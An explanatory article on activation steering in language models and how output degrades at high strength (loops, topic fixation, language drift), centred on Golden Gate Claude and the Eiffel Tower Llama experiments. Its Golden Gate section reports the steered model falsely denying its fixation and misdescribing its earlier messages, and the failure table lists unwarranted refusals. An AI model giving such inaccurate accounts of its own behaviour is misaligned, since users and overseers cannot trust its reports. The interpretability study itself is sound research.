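# How Language Models Break Down When Activation Steering Is Too Strong: Repetition, Topic Fixation and Language Drift

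## What steering does to a model, and how its failures are described

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector (a long list of numbers) to the model's internal state partway through its computation. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues took a model's internal state on the word "Love", subtracted its state on the word "Hate", and added the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

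Researchers steer models to control them, for example to make their text less toxic or their answers more honest, and to check whether a direction they have found inside a model does what they think it does. In both cases they have to decide how much of the direction to add. Too little has no visible effect, while too much, called over-steering, ruins the output in a handful of recognisable ways. Most of the evidence on over-steering comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). These models are small beside the leading commercial systems of 2026, so any given result may not apply to those systems.

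### From text to the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running total. The model first looks up a vector for each token, then passes it through the model's layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation.

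Each layer makes two additions:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feed-forward_ℓ

Attention gathers information from the activations of earlier tokens. In "The bridge shook because it", attention can bring information about the bridge to the position of "it". Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

Before each of these two steps, the model normalises a copy of the activation, rescaling it to a standard length. Llama models do this by dividing by the root mean square of the entries, and an older variant also subtracts their mean. A layer therefore responds mostly to the activation's direction and hardly at all to its length, which matters a lot when someone adds a very long vector.

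After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this final step as p = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)), where h_L is the last activation, LN the normalisation and W_U the unembedding matrix.

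### Adding the vector

Steering inserts one extra addition. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, it is

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Everything after that layer runs as usual on the altered stream. Since layers add to the stream and never wipe it, the extra vector stays there until the end unless some later layer happens to cancel it.

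The vector v usually comes from one of two sources. The first is a difference of means, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Researchers run the model on texts that show the target behaviour and texts that do not, average the activations in each set, and subtract the second average from the first, so that v = μ₊ − μ₋. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) uses a prompt that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, and Braun records the activation at that letter in each. The difference, averaged over 250 such pairs, is a vector for short-sightedness. Averaging helps because it reduces the effect of details specific to any one pair. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*,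 Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit levels off at around 80 to 100 examples, and that vectors from a single pair degraded the text faster as strength rose.

The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active components. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values f_i(x), nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

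x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant vector and d_i is the direction of feature i. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest of these SAEs had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Researchers don't pick the concepts beforehand. They look at which texts activate a feature, give it a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and can then use d_i as a steering vector. There is some reason to doubt the labels. Ronge and Maier (2026) reproduced the basic steering results with open SAEs for Llama 3.1 but found them fragile, as the effect depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

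An SAE feature also allows clamping, which means holding the feature at a chosen value c:

h ← h + (c − f(h)) d

Suppose the target is 8 and the text so far has raised the feature's activation to 3. Clamping adds 5 to reach the target, while plain addition adds the full 8 and brings the total to 11, so it pushes a topic further when that topic has already come up. Templeton and colleagues used clamping, as did Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's public demonstration of a model fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge. Which method works better is unsettled. dlouapre, who tried in 2025 to build an Eiffel Tower counterpart from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found that clamping brought out more of the concept without reducing fluency, but AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, found addition more effective on Google's Gemma models.

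Most people steer a model at its middle layers, where they expect the abstract concepts to be, because features in early layers tend to respond to particular input tokens and features in late layers to particular output tokens. Hao and colleagues tried the layers in turn and got the best results at layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 in the 70-billion-parameter version. But this is a rule of thumb, and earlier layers can work too. When Turner and colleagues steered the older GPT-2-XL towards weddings, intervening at the first layer already had an effect, and the effect was strongest at the sixth.

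Steering methods also differ in which token positions they modify. Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some positions, while CAA adds it at every position after the user's prompt, including each token the model generates. In the experiments of *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, steering only the early tokens made collapse rarer and kept the intended effect.

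### How much is too much

The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and the size of the activations. The length of a difference-of-means vector depends on the data, while SAE directions usually have length one. Activations grow from layer to layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dlouapre measured lengths roughly equal to the layer number. Some papers report α itself, while Templeton and colleagues report multiples of the highest value a feature reached on ordinary text (10 times for the Golden Gate Bridge feature), so the published numbers cannot be compared directly.

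Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation it is added to, ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) set their strengths this way in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, as multiples of the average activation length. For example, a unit vector scaled to length 8 has a relative strength of 8/15, or about 0.53, at layer 15, where activations have a length of about 15. At layer 5, where activations have a length of about 5, the same scaled vector has a relative strength of about 1.6, three times as high.

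Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so we can treat v as exactly perpendicular to h. If h has length 15 and steering adds a length of 8 along v, the new activation has length √(15² + 8²) = 17 and points 28 degrees away from the old one. Normalisation then shrinks it back to standard length, which leaves the original content at 15/17 of its former size, or 88 per cent. Adding 30 instead of 8, for a relative strength of 2, turns the activation by 63 degrees and reduces the original content to 45 per cent. Strong steering therefore adds the concept and also weakens everything else the later layers use, including the question, the grammar of the sentence so far and the language it was in.

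*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) summarises AxBench results as showing that the concept appears more as steering strength rises, while fluency and instruction-following steadily get worse. Studies have not found a single threshold. In dlouapre's tests, the usable strengths fell in a narrow band around half the activation's length, while Luo and colleagues often needed a vector at least as long as the activation. Larger models seem to tolerate stronger steering, since the 70-billion-parameter model in Hao and colleagues' tests stayed coherent at strengths where the 8-billion-parameter model broke down.

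### Picking tokens and feeding them back

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so lowering it makes sampling favour the most probable tokens more strongly. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, they get 73 and 27 per cent at temperature 1, and 88 and 12 per cent at temperature 0.5. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. With a penalty of 1.1, which dlouapre used together with temperature 0.5, a logit of 2 falls to about 1.8.

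These decoding settings can hide or expose a failure. Under greedy decoding, a model whose most probable continuation is the phrase it has just produced will keep repeating that phrase, because there is no random sampling to break the loop. A repetition penalty makes the same model repeat itself less without acting on its activations. Loop rates from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the experiments used comparable decoding settings.

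Each token the model generates becomes input for the next step, so an early error becomes part of the text that the model must continue. A stray "tower tower" at the start of a reply makes a third "tower" more likely, with or without steering. Steering also affects later tokens because models store intermediate results for past tokens, to avoid recomputing them, and attention keeps using those results. These effects can build up, so a strength that is harmless for one sentence may cause problems over a page. *Improving Activation Steering*, a project page for a 2026 paper, describes how stored results from steered tokens turn a local change into a cumulative loss of coherence over a long conversation. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also treats accumulation over tokens as a cause of drift, alongside steering strength.

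### The forms of failure

Suppose someone asks a model how to boil an egg while a researcher steers it towards lighthouses. Every reply in this table is invented.

| Pattern | What happens | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic fixation | Fluent text keeps returning to the steered concept | "Eight minutes, about as long as it takes to climb a lighthouse and admire the lamp." |
| Repetition collapse | The output loops on a token, word or phrase | "Put the egg in the light the light the light the light" |
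| Grammatical breakdown | Words no longer form sentences | "Egg into is water lighthouse when the boiling of keeper." |
| Language drift | The language or script changes unasked | "Put the egg in boiling water und warten Sie acht Minuten." |
| Truncation collapse | The output stops almost at once | "The" |
| Refusals and off-topic replies | The reply declines a harmless request or answers some other one | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." / "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday." |

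Real cases often mix these failures. When Luo and colleagues steered a model towards terms for scientific testing methods, it kept repeating "the determination of the method for", which is both a loop and loosely on topic. The list is also incomplete. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) tested steering on summaries of dialogues, news and scientific papers, and found that high strengths led to repetition and also to invented facts, which a reader can easily miss in fluent prose.

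The most common automatic measure of breakdown is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity is high for word salad but low for a loop, because the next word is obvious after a few rounds. At a probability of 98 per cent per token, it is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. A study that checks only for high perplexity will therefore miss a model that is stuck on one word. *CircuitSteer* (2026) accepts only a window of normalised perplexity for this reason, counting values near zero as repetitive or collapsed text and values above 1.5 as incoherent over-steering.

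Counting repeats directly is cruder but catches loops better. "The light the light the light" contains four three-word sequences, two of which repeat earlier ones, so its repetition rate is 0.5. dlouapre found that a rate above 0.2 in short answers usually indicated a problem. Neither measure is much use for detecting polite refusals or one-word replies, so studies of those have to count words or have the output evaluated by a person or, more usually now, another model.

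### One cause or several

The usual explanation for these failures is the off-distribution hypothesis. Training fits a model's layers to the activations that ordinary text produces, and a large steering vector pushes activations outside that range. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, and the output degrades.

Hao and colleagues attribute the gibberish in their strength tests to activations leaving their usual region, but they don't test this separately. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that the further an activation lies from that region, the less reliably the remaining layers decode it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering vector, the probability that any prompt would produce the steered activation is zero. This theorem doesn't strongly support the hypothesis, because it applies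 at gentle strengths too, where the text comes out fine. Prompts can be listed one by one while vectors fill a continuum, so random steering misses every natural activation even when the steering is weak. Producing an activation that no prompt could produce is therefore not harmful in itself. If the hypothesis is right, the damage must depend on how far the activation is moved from the usual region, and perhaps also on the direction.

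The explanation that later layers get strange inputs also fits a loop, a switch into Chinese or an empty reply about equally well, so it doesn't predict which will occur. Some failures may not need this explanation. A vector that raises the score of one token at every step could produce a loop even with every layer working as trained. To test whether all the failures come from activations that have strayed too far, or each needs its own explanation, researchers could move steered activations back towards normal ones and see which failures go away.

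## Golden Gate Claude: fluent text fixed on one topic

Golden Gate Claude is the best-known case of topic fixation. Anthropic released this version of Claude 3 Sonnet to the public in May 2024, and it brought almost any conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend 10 dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic took the model down after 24 hours.

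Many people had never heard of steering before they saw Golden Gate Claude, but researchers in the field were less surprised. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), said it differed from earlier steering in degree, not in kind, though he added that Sonnet was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer. His comment is quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*.

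### Ten times the maximum

Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature with the largest of their SAEs, at Sonnet's middle layer. To check the label, they had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages that activated the feature. Nearly all the passages with the strongest activations referred to the bridge, while those with weaker activations included mentions of other landmarks and similar bridges. The feature also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

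*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. This is a good reason to doubt that the label describes everything the feature does. The objection matters less for steering, because the label fits best when the feature is most active, and the researchers pushed it far beyond its usual maximum.

To do this, they first split each activation into the part that the SAE could rebuild and a leftover error. They then set the bridge feature in the rebuilt part to 10 times its highest value on the SAE's training text, added the error back unchanged, and let the remaining layers run. They repeated this at every token, including those in the user's question.

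Clamping the feature to 10 times its natural maximum is nearly the same as adding a constant vector. Ordinary text activates the feature somewhere between 0 and that maximum, so the clamp adds between 9 and 10 times the maximum, whatever the conversation is about.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, while clamping changes only one. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

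The factor of 10 comes from the research paper, but Anthropic's announcement of the public version gives no number. Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper, told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (2024) only that the setting was high enough that the bridge kept coming up but low enough that the model didn't just repeat "bridge".

### What the model wrote

Anthropic asked Sonnet, "what is your physical form?" Without steering, it replied that it was an AI and had no physical form. With the feature turned up, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its form as "the iconic bridge itself". The steered reply is grammatical, in the first person and answers the question, but it is factually wrong.

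On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described asking Golden Gate Claude for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply was laid out like a recipe, with a title, a list of ingredients with quantities, and seven numbered steps, but pretzels were not among the ingredients and none of the steps made any. The ingredients included flour, sugar, chocolate chips, a gallon of seawater and a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks ("or other bricks if unavailable"). The instructions were to melt the chocolate over low heat, as in a real recipe, and then pour it over the bridge, which "will remain accessible for pedestrians". Another step was to cross above the bridge by balloon or helicopter.

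Other replies also kept a normal form but took specific details from the bridge. Batson said that when asked for a program to load a file, the model wrote code that opened a file called goldengatebridge.txt. When asked about the Rwandan genocide, which took place in 1994, the model wrote a normal factual sentence that put it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937, the year the bridge opened, then immediately marked the sentence as false.

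The model's statements about its own behaviour were also unreliable. riceissa (2024) posted a conversation, *golden gate claude, round 1*, that begins with the model welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When riceissa asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it answered "I'm not actually obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge" and said its role was to provide information about landmarks like the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and claimed that its first message had not mentioned the bridge at all and had "only described views of the iconic bridge".

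Yet in the same conversation it answered "who are you?" almost correctly. It said that it was Claude, that Anthropic had made it and that it had no physical form, but added that it was particularly fascinated by the bridge. This may be because the public version used a weaker setting than the paper, or because steering changes the stock answer to "who are you?" less easily than the answer to a rarer question about physical form.

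The UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* compares the replies to symptoms of dementia. The lab presented a selection of the replies to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient. Opus listed perseveration (returning to a subject after the conversation has moved on) and confabulation, with grammar and fluency intact. The list is a reasonably accurate description of the text, but it is weak medical evidence because the framing strongly suggested a diagnosis. People also chose which of all these examples to share, so the examples don't show how often the model gave a dull, correct answer.

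### Why the bridge keeps coming back

The added vector stays in the residual stream, so at each token, every layer after the middle one receives a strong signal that the text is about the bridge. This raises the logits of bridge-related words.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can leave grammar intact. Suppose steering raises the logit of "bridge" by 5 relative to all other tokens, which multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. In a list of ingredients, where many nouns could come next, "bridge" might start with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and steering raises it to about 13 per cent. In the middle of a fixed phrase, where it might start at 1 in 100 million, it rises only to about 1 in 700,000, so the phrase almost always continues as normal. A reply with 20 open places like the one in the ingredients list would mention the bridge at least once about 94 per cent of the time.

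If the logit instead rises by 20, the odds go up by a factor of nearly 500 million. "Bridge" then has a probability of about 83 per cent even in the middle of the fixed phrase, and the sentence becomes incoherent. In a real model the increase varies with context, because the later layers transform the vector before it reaches the logits. But the calculation matches the overall pattern of fluent fixation at moderate strength and one repeated token at extreme strength.

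The model's own text adds to the effect, since a sentence about pedestrians on the bridge is a more natural continuation once the recipe contains bridge bricks. The clamp holds the bridge feature at the same value throughout, so the added effect must come from elsewhere, such as attention to the earlier mentions or unclamped features like those for fog or San Francisco.

Researchers could test how much the clamp and the text already written each contribute by switching the clamp off after the first paragraph and recomputing the stored results for the earlier tokens without it. If the model kept writing about the bridge, only the earlier text could be causing it.

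The text the model has already written can also lead it away from the bridge. Batson told Hard Fork that the model corrected itself in the Rwanda answer because it constantly reads what it has written so far and reacts to it. He described the replies as a mixture of ordinary Claude and extra "bridgeness".

Steering along the bridge direction also steers the model slightly toward related topics, because their directions overlap with it. Anthropic found features near the bridge feature for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco. This overlap may be why Golden Gate Claude recommended eating cioppino, a San Francisco fish stew, on the bridge when someone asked about its favourite food.

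### A fixation without a goal

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that Golden Gate Claude didn't want to talk about the bridge, because it never steered conversations strategically to talk about it as much as possible and just brought it up all the time where it didn't fit. The pretzel recipe, which had bricks in its ingredients, supports this. A system trying to get the most bridge talk out of a conversation would gain very little from adding bricks, and could have given a normal recipe and then asked whether the user had ever been to San Francisco.

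riceissa also tried a game in which the model was not to mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model agreed, and in the same sentence promised not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". Asked how it was, it talked about low fog and the wind in the bay area. In a second round, it offered a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. By the last attempt the Golden Gate Bridge was rising majestically to the west.

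The instruction had some effect, since the bridge's full name disappeared for the first four replies. But the clamp was still pushing the concept, which led to mentions of fog and orange paint. These hints don't seem to have been a deliberate way around the rules, because the model broke the rules just as readily in sentences where it promised to keep them. It usually conceded when riceissa pointed this out, though in the second round it first denied having mentioned San Francisco.

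A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* remembers that the model often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded. This fits the idea of an intrusion, in which the user's question and the added vector pull the text in different directions. The same commenter remembers other conversations in which the model seemed thrilled to think about nothing but the bridge, and riceissa's transcript ends with the model saying it will never tire of admiring it. This enthusiasm is only weak evidence of a preference, because a push towards text about a famous landmark would produce gushing travel prose whether or not the model had one.

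A model that gave up mentioning the bridge now in order to mention it more later would be better evidence of a goal. For example, a user could promise a long conversation about the bridge in return for one reply that leaves it out. A model that was planning would leave it out, whereas a constant push toward the bridge at every token would continue despite the offer. A reply that mentioned the bridge anyway would prove less, because the model might have the goal but be unable to stop itself. Leading questions from the model, asked several turns before the bridge came up, would also count against reading the mentions as intrusions. The transcripts here show neither behavior, though short chats leave little room for planning.

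### How well the later layers could read it

The intrusions are full of accurate details about the bridge, such as the toll, the orange paint, the suspension cables, the fog and the year 1937. To produce them, the later layers must have treated the added vector as information about the bridge and retrieved related details. They could still process the altered activation as an exaggerated version of a state that the model reaches whenever it processes text about the bridge. So a model can still produce grammatical prose when an activation goes far outside its normal range in one direction. But Golden Gate Claude no longer balanced the bridge against everything else in the conversation.

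A steered model can write fluently and still be impaired in other ways. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the same model with 29 other features, related to social biases and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. If these strengths use the same units as the original paper, the bridge experiment at 10 was outside the −5 to 5 range. One user of Golden Gate Claude, Jskf, complained that it misread questions and wished for a slider to turn the feature down. The misreading would make sense if the public version, like the original paper's experiments, clamped the feature while the model read the question as well as while it answered.

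Anthropic also suggests that strong steering may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. This is compatible with the idea of an exaggerated but familiar state. Ordinary text about the bridge activates the same feature, but it would also activate related features, which the clamp does not raise to match.

Other vectors may not produce a readable exaggeration. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a test in which Google's Gemma 3 models had to say what kind of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the activation for "owl" minus the activation for "hawk". The larger models became incoherent before they ever answered "owl". This was a harder test than getting a model to mention a bridge, because the vector came from a single pair of words and had to overcome a known fact.

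Anthropic published no strength sweep for the bridge feature. Fixation was fluent at 10 times the maximum, and about 100 times typically ruined the output for features in general, but we don't know where in between the bridge text would have broken down, or whether it would have done so gradually. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed Sonnet's size, and outsiders can't convert the factor of 10 into a relative strength. A comparison with a random vector of the same length would also help. If only the random vector ruined the text, we could attribute the fluency to the familiar direction; otherwise, Sonnet may simply have tolerated a push of that size. The demonstration shows that readable fixation is possible at one strong setting, and dlouapre traced the effect of changing the strength in an open model, the Eiffel Tower Llama.

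## The Eiffel Tower Llama: from no effect to fixation to loops

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre of Hugging Face tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model anyone can download, using the Eiffel Tower as the topic. Unlike Anthropic, he published results for a range of steering strengths. With weak steering, the model wrote normally. With stronger steering, it began to mention the tower, but its prose also got worse. With even stronger steering, it repeated a fragment of a word over and over and no longer mentioned the tower.

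### One feature among 131,072

Louapre found his steering vector on Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up SAE features and steer open models with them. The SAE for layer 15, near the middle of the model, had one feature, number 21576, that clearly stood for the Eiffel Tower. It is one of 131,072 features in that SAE and is active on 0.007 per cent of tokens, or about 1 in 14,000. Its highest activation on ordinary text was 4.77.

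Llama splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, "E", "iff" and "el". The feature is most active at "el", which completes the name. Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens whose logits rise most when the feature's direction is applied directly to the unembedding matrix. They include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which have nothing to do with the tower, and the largest value is only 0.07. The layers after layer 15 must therefore turn the vector into words about the tower, since it doesn't directly raise the score of "Eiffel".

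Activations at this layer have a length of about 15, so the relative strength is about α/15. Louapre assumed that the added vector should be no longer than the activation, so he searched only within that limit.

### How to score a steered answer

Louapre took his main scores from AxBench. Another language model reads each answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it mentions the concept, whether it is a reasonable response to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. AxBench used GPT-4o mini as the judge in the version that Louapre followed, and he used GPT-OSS, a more recent open model from OpenAI. The three scores c, i and f are then combined in a harmonic mean:

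H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any score is 0

With an ordinary average, an unsteered answer that never mentions the tower, with scores of 0, 2 and 2, would get 1.33 and beat an answer that scores 1 on all three. The harmonic mean gives the first answer 0 and the second 1. Its only possible values for a single answer are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

He also wanted measures that didn't require three calls to a judge. One was the repetition rate for three-word sequences, another was whether the word "eiffel" appeared, and the third was surprise, the logarithm of the answer's perplexity under the unsteered model. A surprise of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent per token, and a surprise of 2 to 14 per cent. Both extremes are undesirable, because very low surprise means the unsteered model could easily have written the same answer and very high surprise suggests gibberish.

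The judge's concept scores are probably a little too low. Louapre noticed that the judge sometimes didn't count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, ran AxBench on other features and also saw it score texts 0 for concept when they plainly matched the label. But strict scoring can't explain a page of repeated letters.

### The three ranges

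For the sweep, Louapre used 50 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of about 800 general instructions. He set the temperature to 1 and limited each answer to 256 tokens.

| Strength α | Relative strength | Concept score | Instruction following and fluency | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | 0 | Close to 2 | Ordinary answers |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Rises | Fall abruptly | Mentions of the tower, with more repetition |
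| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Falls again | Fall to about 0 | Loops such as "E E E E" |

The change in the middle range is concentrated at strengths of 7 to 9, around half the activation's length. The harmonic mean peaked at about 0.45 at a strength of 8.5, where the concept score was about 0.75, instruction following 1.5 and fluency 1.0. The model started to mention the tower at about the same strength at which its prose started to fail. Golden Gate Claude seemed to have a comfortable range in which it was both fixated and fluent, but this model did not.

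Dilution of the original activation doesn't seem enough to explain such an abrupt fall. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, the original content keeps 95 per cent of its size at a strength of 5 and 83 per cent at a strength of 10. It would be odd if that difference alone made grammar fail at 10 but not at 5. Something probably amplifies the damage. The model's errors may compound as it reads its own output, or the later layers may react disproportionately to this direction once it is strong enough.

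Above a steering strength of 10, the concept score falls as the prose gets worse, because the output becomes a string of Es from which a reader couldn't guess the topic. "E" is the first token of "Eiffel", so the loop may be the model repeatedly starting the name without reaching "iff". If so, the vector still influences which token comes out, but the model can no longer follow one token with the right next one.

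This makes a low concept score ambiguous. Someone who sees no mention of the tower might reasonably raise the strength, which helps at a strength of 4 but makes the output worse at 13. Only measuring fluency or repetition distinguishes the two cases. The rise and fall probably also explains why Louapre found zero correlation between repetition and the concept score. The concept score first rises with repetition and then falls, and these opposite trends cancel out in a single correlation coefficient.

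### The right strength depends on the question

The ranges in the table are averages over 50 prompts, and results varied greatly from prompt to prompt. At the same strength, the model answered some prompts well and failed completely on others.

Louapre gives two examples from Neuronpedia's steering page in which different prompts needed different strengths. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8, which worked well, but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8, except perhaps a hint of French food and culture, and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. A strength between 8 and 11 might have worked for both prompts, but no single strength worked reliably across the full set.

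We can only guess why these two prompts differ. "Who are you?" has a short answer that depends on one noun, and the tower can replace that noun immediately. A request for business ideas usually leads to a long list of common ideas (the unsteered model offered online shops, freelance writing and pet sitting), and the vector has to outweigh each of them. The familiar list format may also keep the text on track at a strength that breaks a freer answer. Two prompts aren't enough to establish this, and because sampling is random, another run might have turned out differently.

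Any published threshold is less precise than it looks, because the strength at which output breaks down depends on the prompt. Average fluency may fall gradually even if the output for each prompt breaks down over a small increase in strength, since those increases can occur at different points. Louapre's averages fell abruptly, which suggests that the outputs for many of the prompts broke down at similar strengths.

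### Steering against simply asking

Louapre then fixed the strength at 8.5 and ran a larger test with 400 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. For comparison, he gave the unsteered model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's question) telling it to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

The prompted model did better than the steered model on every measure. Its harmonic mean was 1.67, against 0.44 for the steered model, and its fluency was 1.55 against 0.78. The steered model scored 1.03 for concept and 1.35 for instruction following, and on average 27 per cent of its three-word sequences were repeats. However, Louapre thought the prompted model seemed to mention the tower only to meet a requirement.

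The 0.44 is worse than the three averages suggest. Applying the formula to those averages (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78) gives about 1.0, but Louapre calculated the score for each answer and then averaged the results. An answer without a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44 per cent of the answers avoided a zero. Some answers worked, but more than half failed completely on at least one of the three criteria, with no tower, no fluency or no connection to the question.

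The concept score was higher than in the sweep at the same strength (1.03 against about 0.75), and fluency was lower (0.78 against about 1.0). The answers could be twice as long, so the model had more room to mention the tower and to fall into a loop. This fits the idea that damage accumulates as the model generates more tokens, though the prompts were also different and the scores were noisy.

AxBench had reported a harmonic mean of about 0.2 for SAE steering and about 0.9 for prompting. Louapre's steered model did better than AxBench's, but he used a different model, different SAEs and one concept instead of many, so the comparison means little. In both tests, prompting worked much better than steering with an SAE feature.

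### What a repetition penalty can repair

In the sweep of this model, repetition had a strong negative correlation (−0.9) with both fluency and instruction following. Surprise had a weaker correlation with fluency (−0.67), so counting repeats was the better simple test of fluency. Surprise also rose with repetition (a correlation of 0.53), although a loop should become easy to predict after a few rounds. Presumably, many of the repetitive answers were not pure loops but also contained odd words.

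Increasing the steering strength could have caused both the loops and the low fluency scores, so the correlation between them doesn't show that the loops lowered fluency. Louapre's next experiment comes closer to testing whether they did. He lowered the temperature to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1. These changes reduced repetition and clearly improved fluency, without making the model mention the tower less or follow instructions worse.

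The repetition penalty changes only the final logits, so it can only demote a repeated token and let the next candidate through. If the result is a good sentence, the steered layers must still have been computing a sensible continuation and ranking it just below the repeated token. If steering had destroyed the model's grammar, the penalty would have turned the loops into jumbled words, and the judge would have marked those down too.

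Suppose the repeated token has a logit of 20 and a sensible alternative has 19. At temperature 1, the model picks the repeated token 73 per cent of the time. The penalty lowers that token's logit to 18.2, and at temperature 0.5 the model then picks it only 16 per cent of the time. The next step starts from text without the repeat, so preventing one early repetition can prevent a whole loop. But if the alternative has a logit of only 15, the model still picks the repeated token more than 99 per cent of the time, with or without the penalty.

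The penalty can therefore break only mild loops, in which a good alternative scores almost as high as the repeated token. Louapre tried it at a strength of 8.5, in the middle range, so we don't know whether sensible continuations survive at strengths that produce "E E E E", where the repeated token's lead may be far too large for a penalty of 1.1. He also changed the temperature and the penalty together, so we don't know how much each contributed. A lower temperature alone would make the loop in this example worse, since it favours the most probable token. If it helped, it was probably by making the model pick fewer unlikely words.

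AxBench deliberately left out the penalty, on the grounds that it often doesn't resemble how people normally use a model. That is a fair choice for comparing steering methods, but some of the poor fluency in such tests may therefore come from how the next token is picked.

### Clamping, and more features at once

Clamping the feature at 8.5, instead of adding 8.5 to it, made Louapre's model mention the tower more, according to both the judge and the count of "eiffel". AxBench found the opposite, which he suggests may be due to the different model or concept.

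Louapre suggests that clamping might help by preventing overshoot when the model has just written "Eiffel" and the feature is already active. That should mostly have reduced loops and improved fluency, but fluency hardly changed. He also suggests, as a hypothesis that needs more work, that clamping may counteract suppressor features, which would weaken the Eiffel Tower concept when it gets too strong. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because an SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so clamping it to 8.5 never adds more than 8.5 at that layer. Clamping the whole component of the model's activation along the feature's direction could add more, because that component can be negative.

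He then steered with several features together. This is relevant to the off-distribution hypothesis, because raising a feature without the features that usually occur with it creates an unfamiliar combination. He found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers and chose eight from layers 11 to 23. He set their strengths using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next combination to try.

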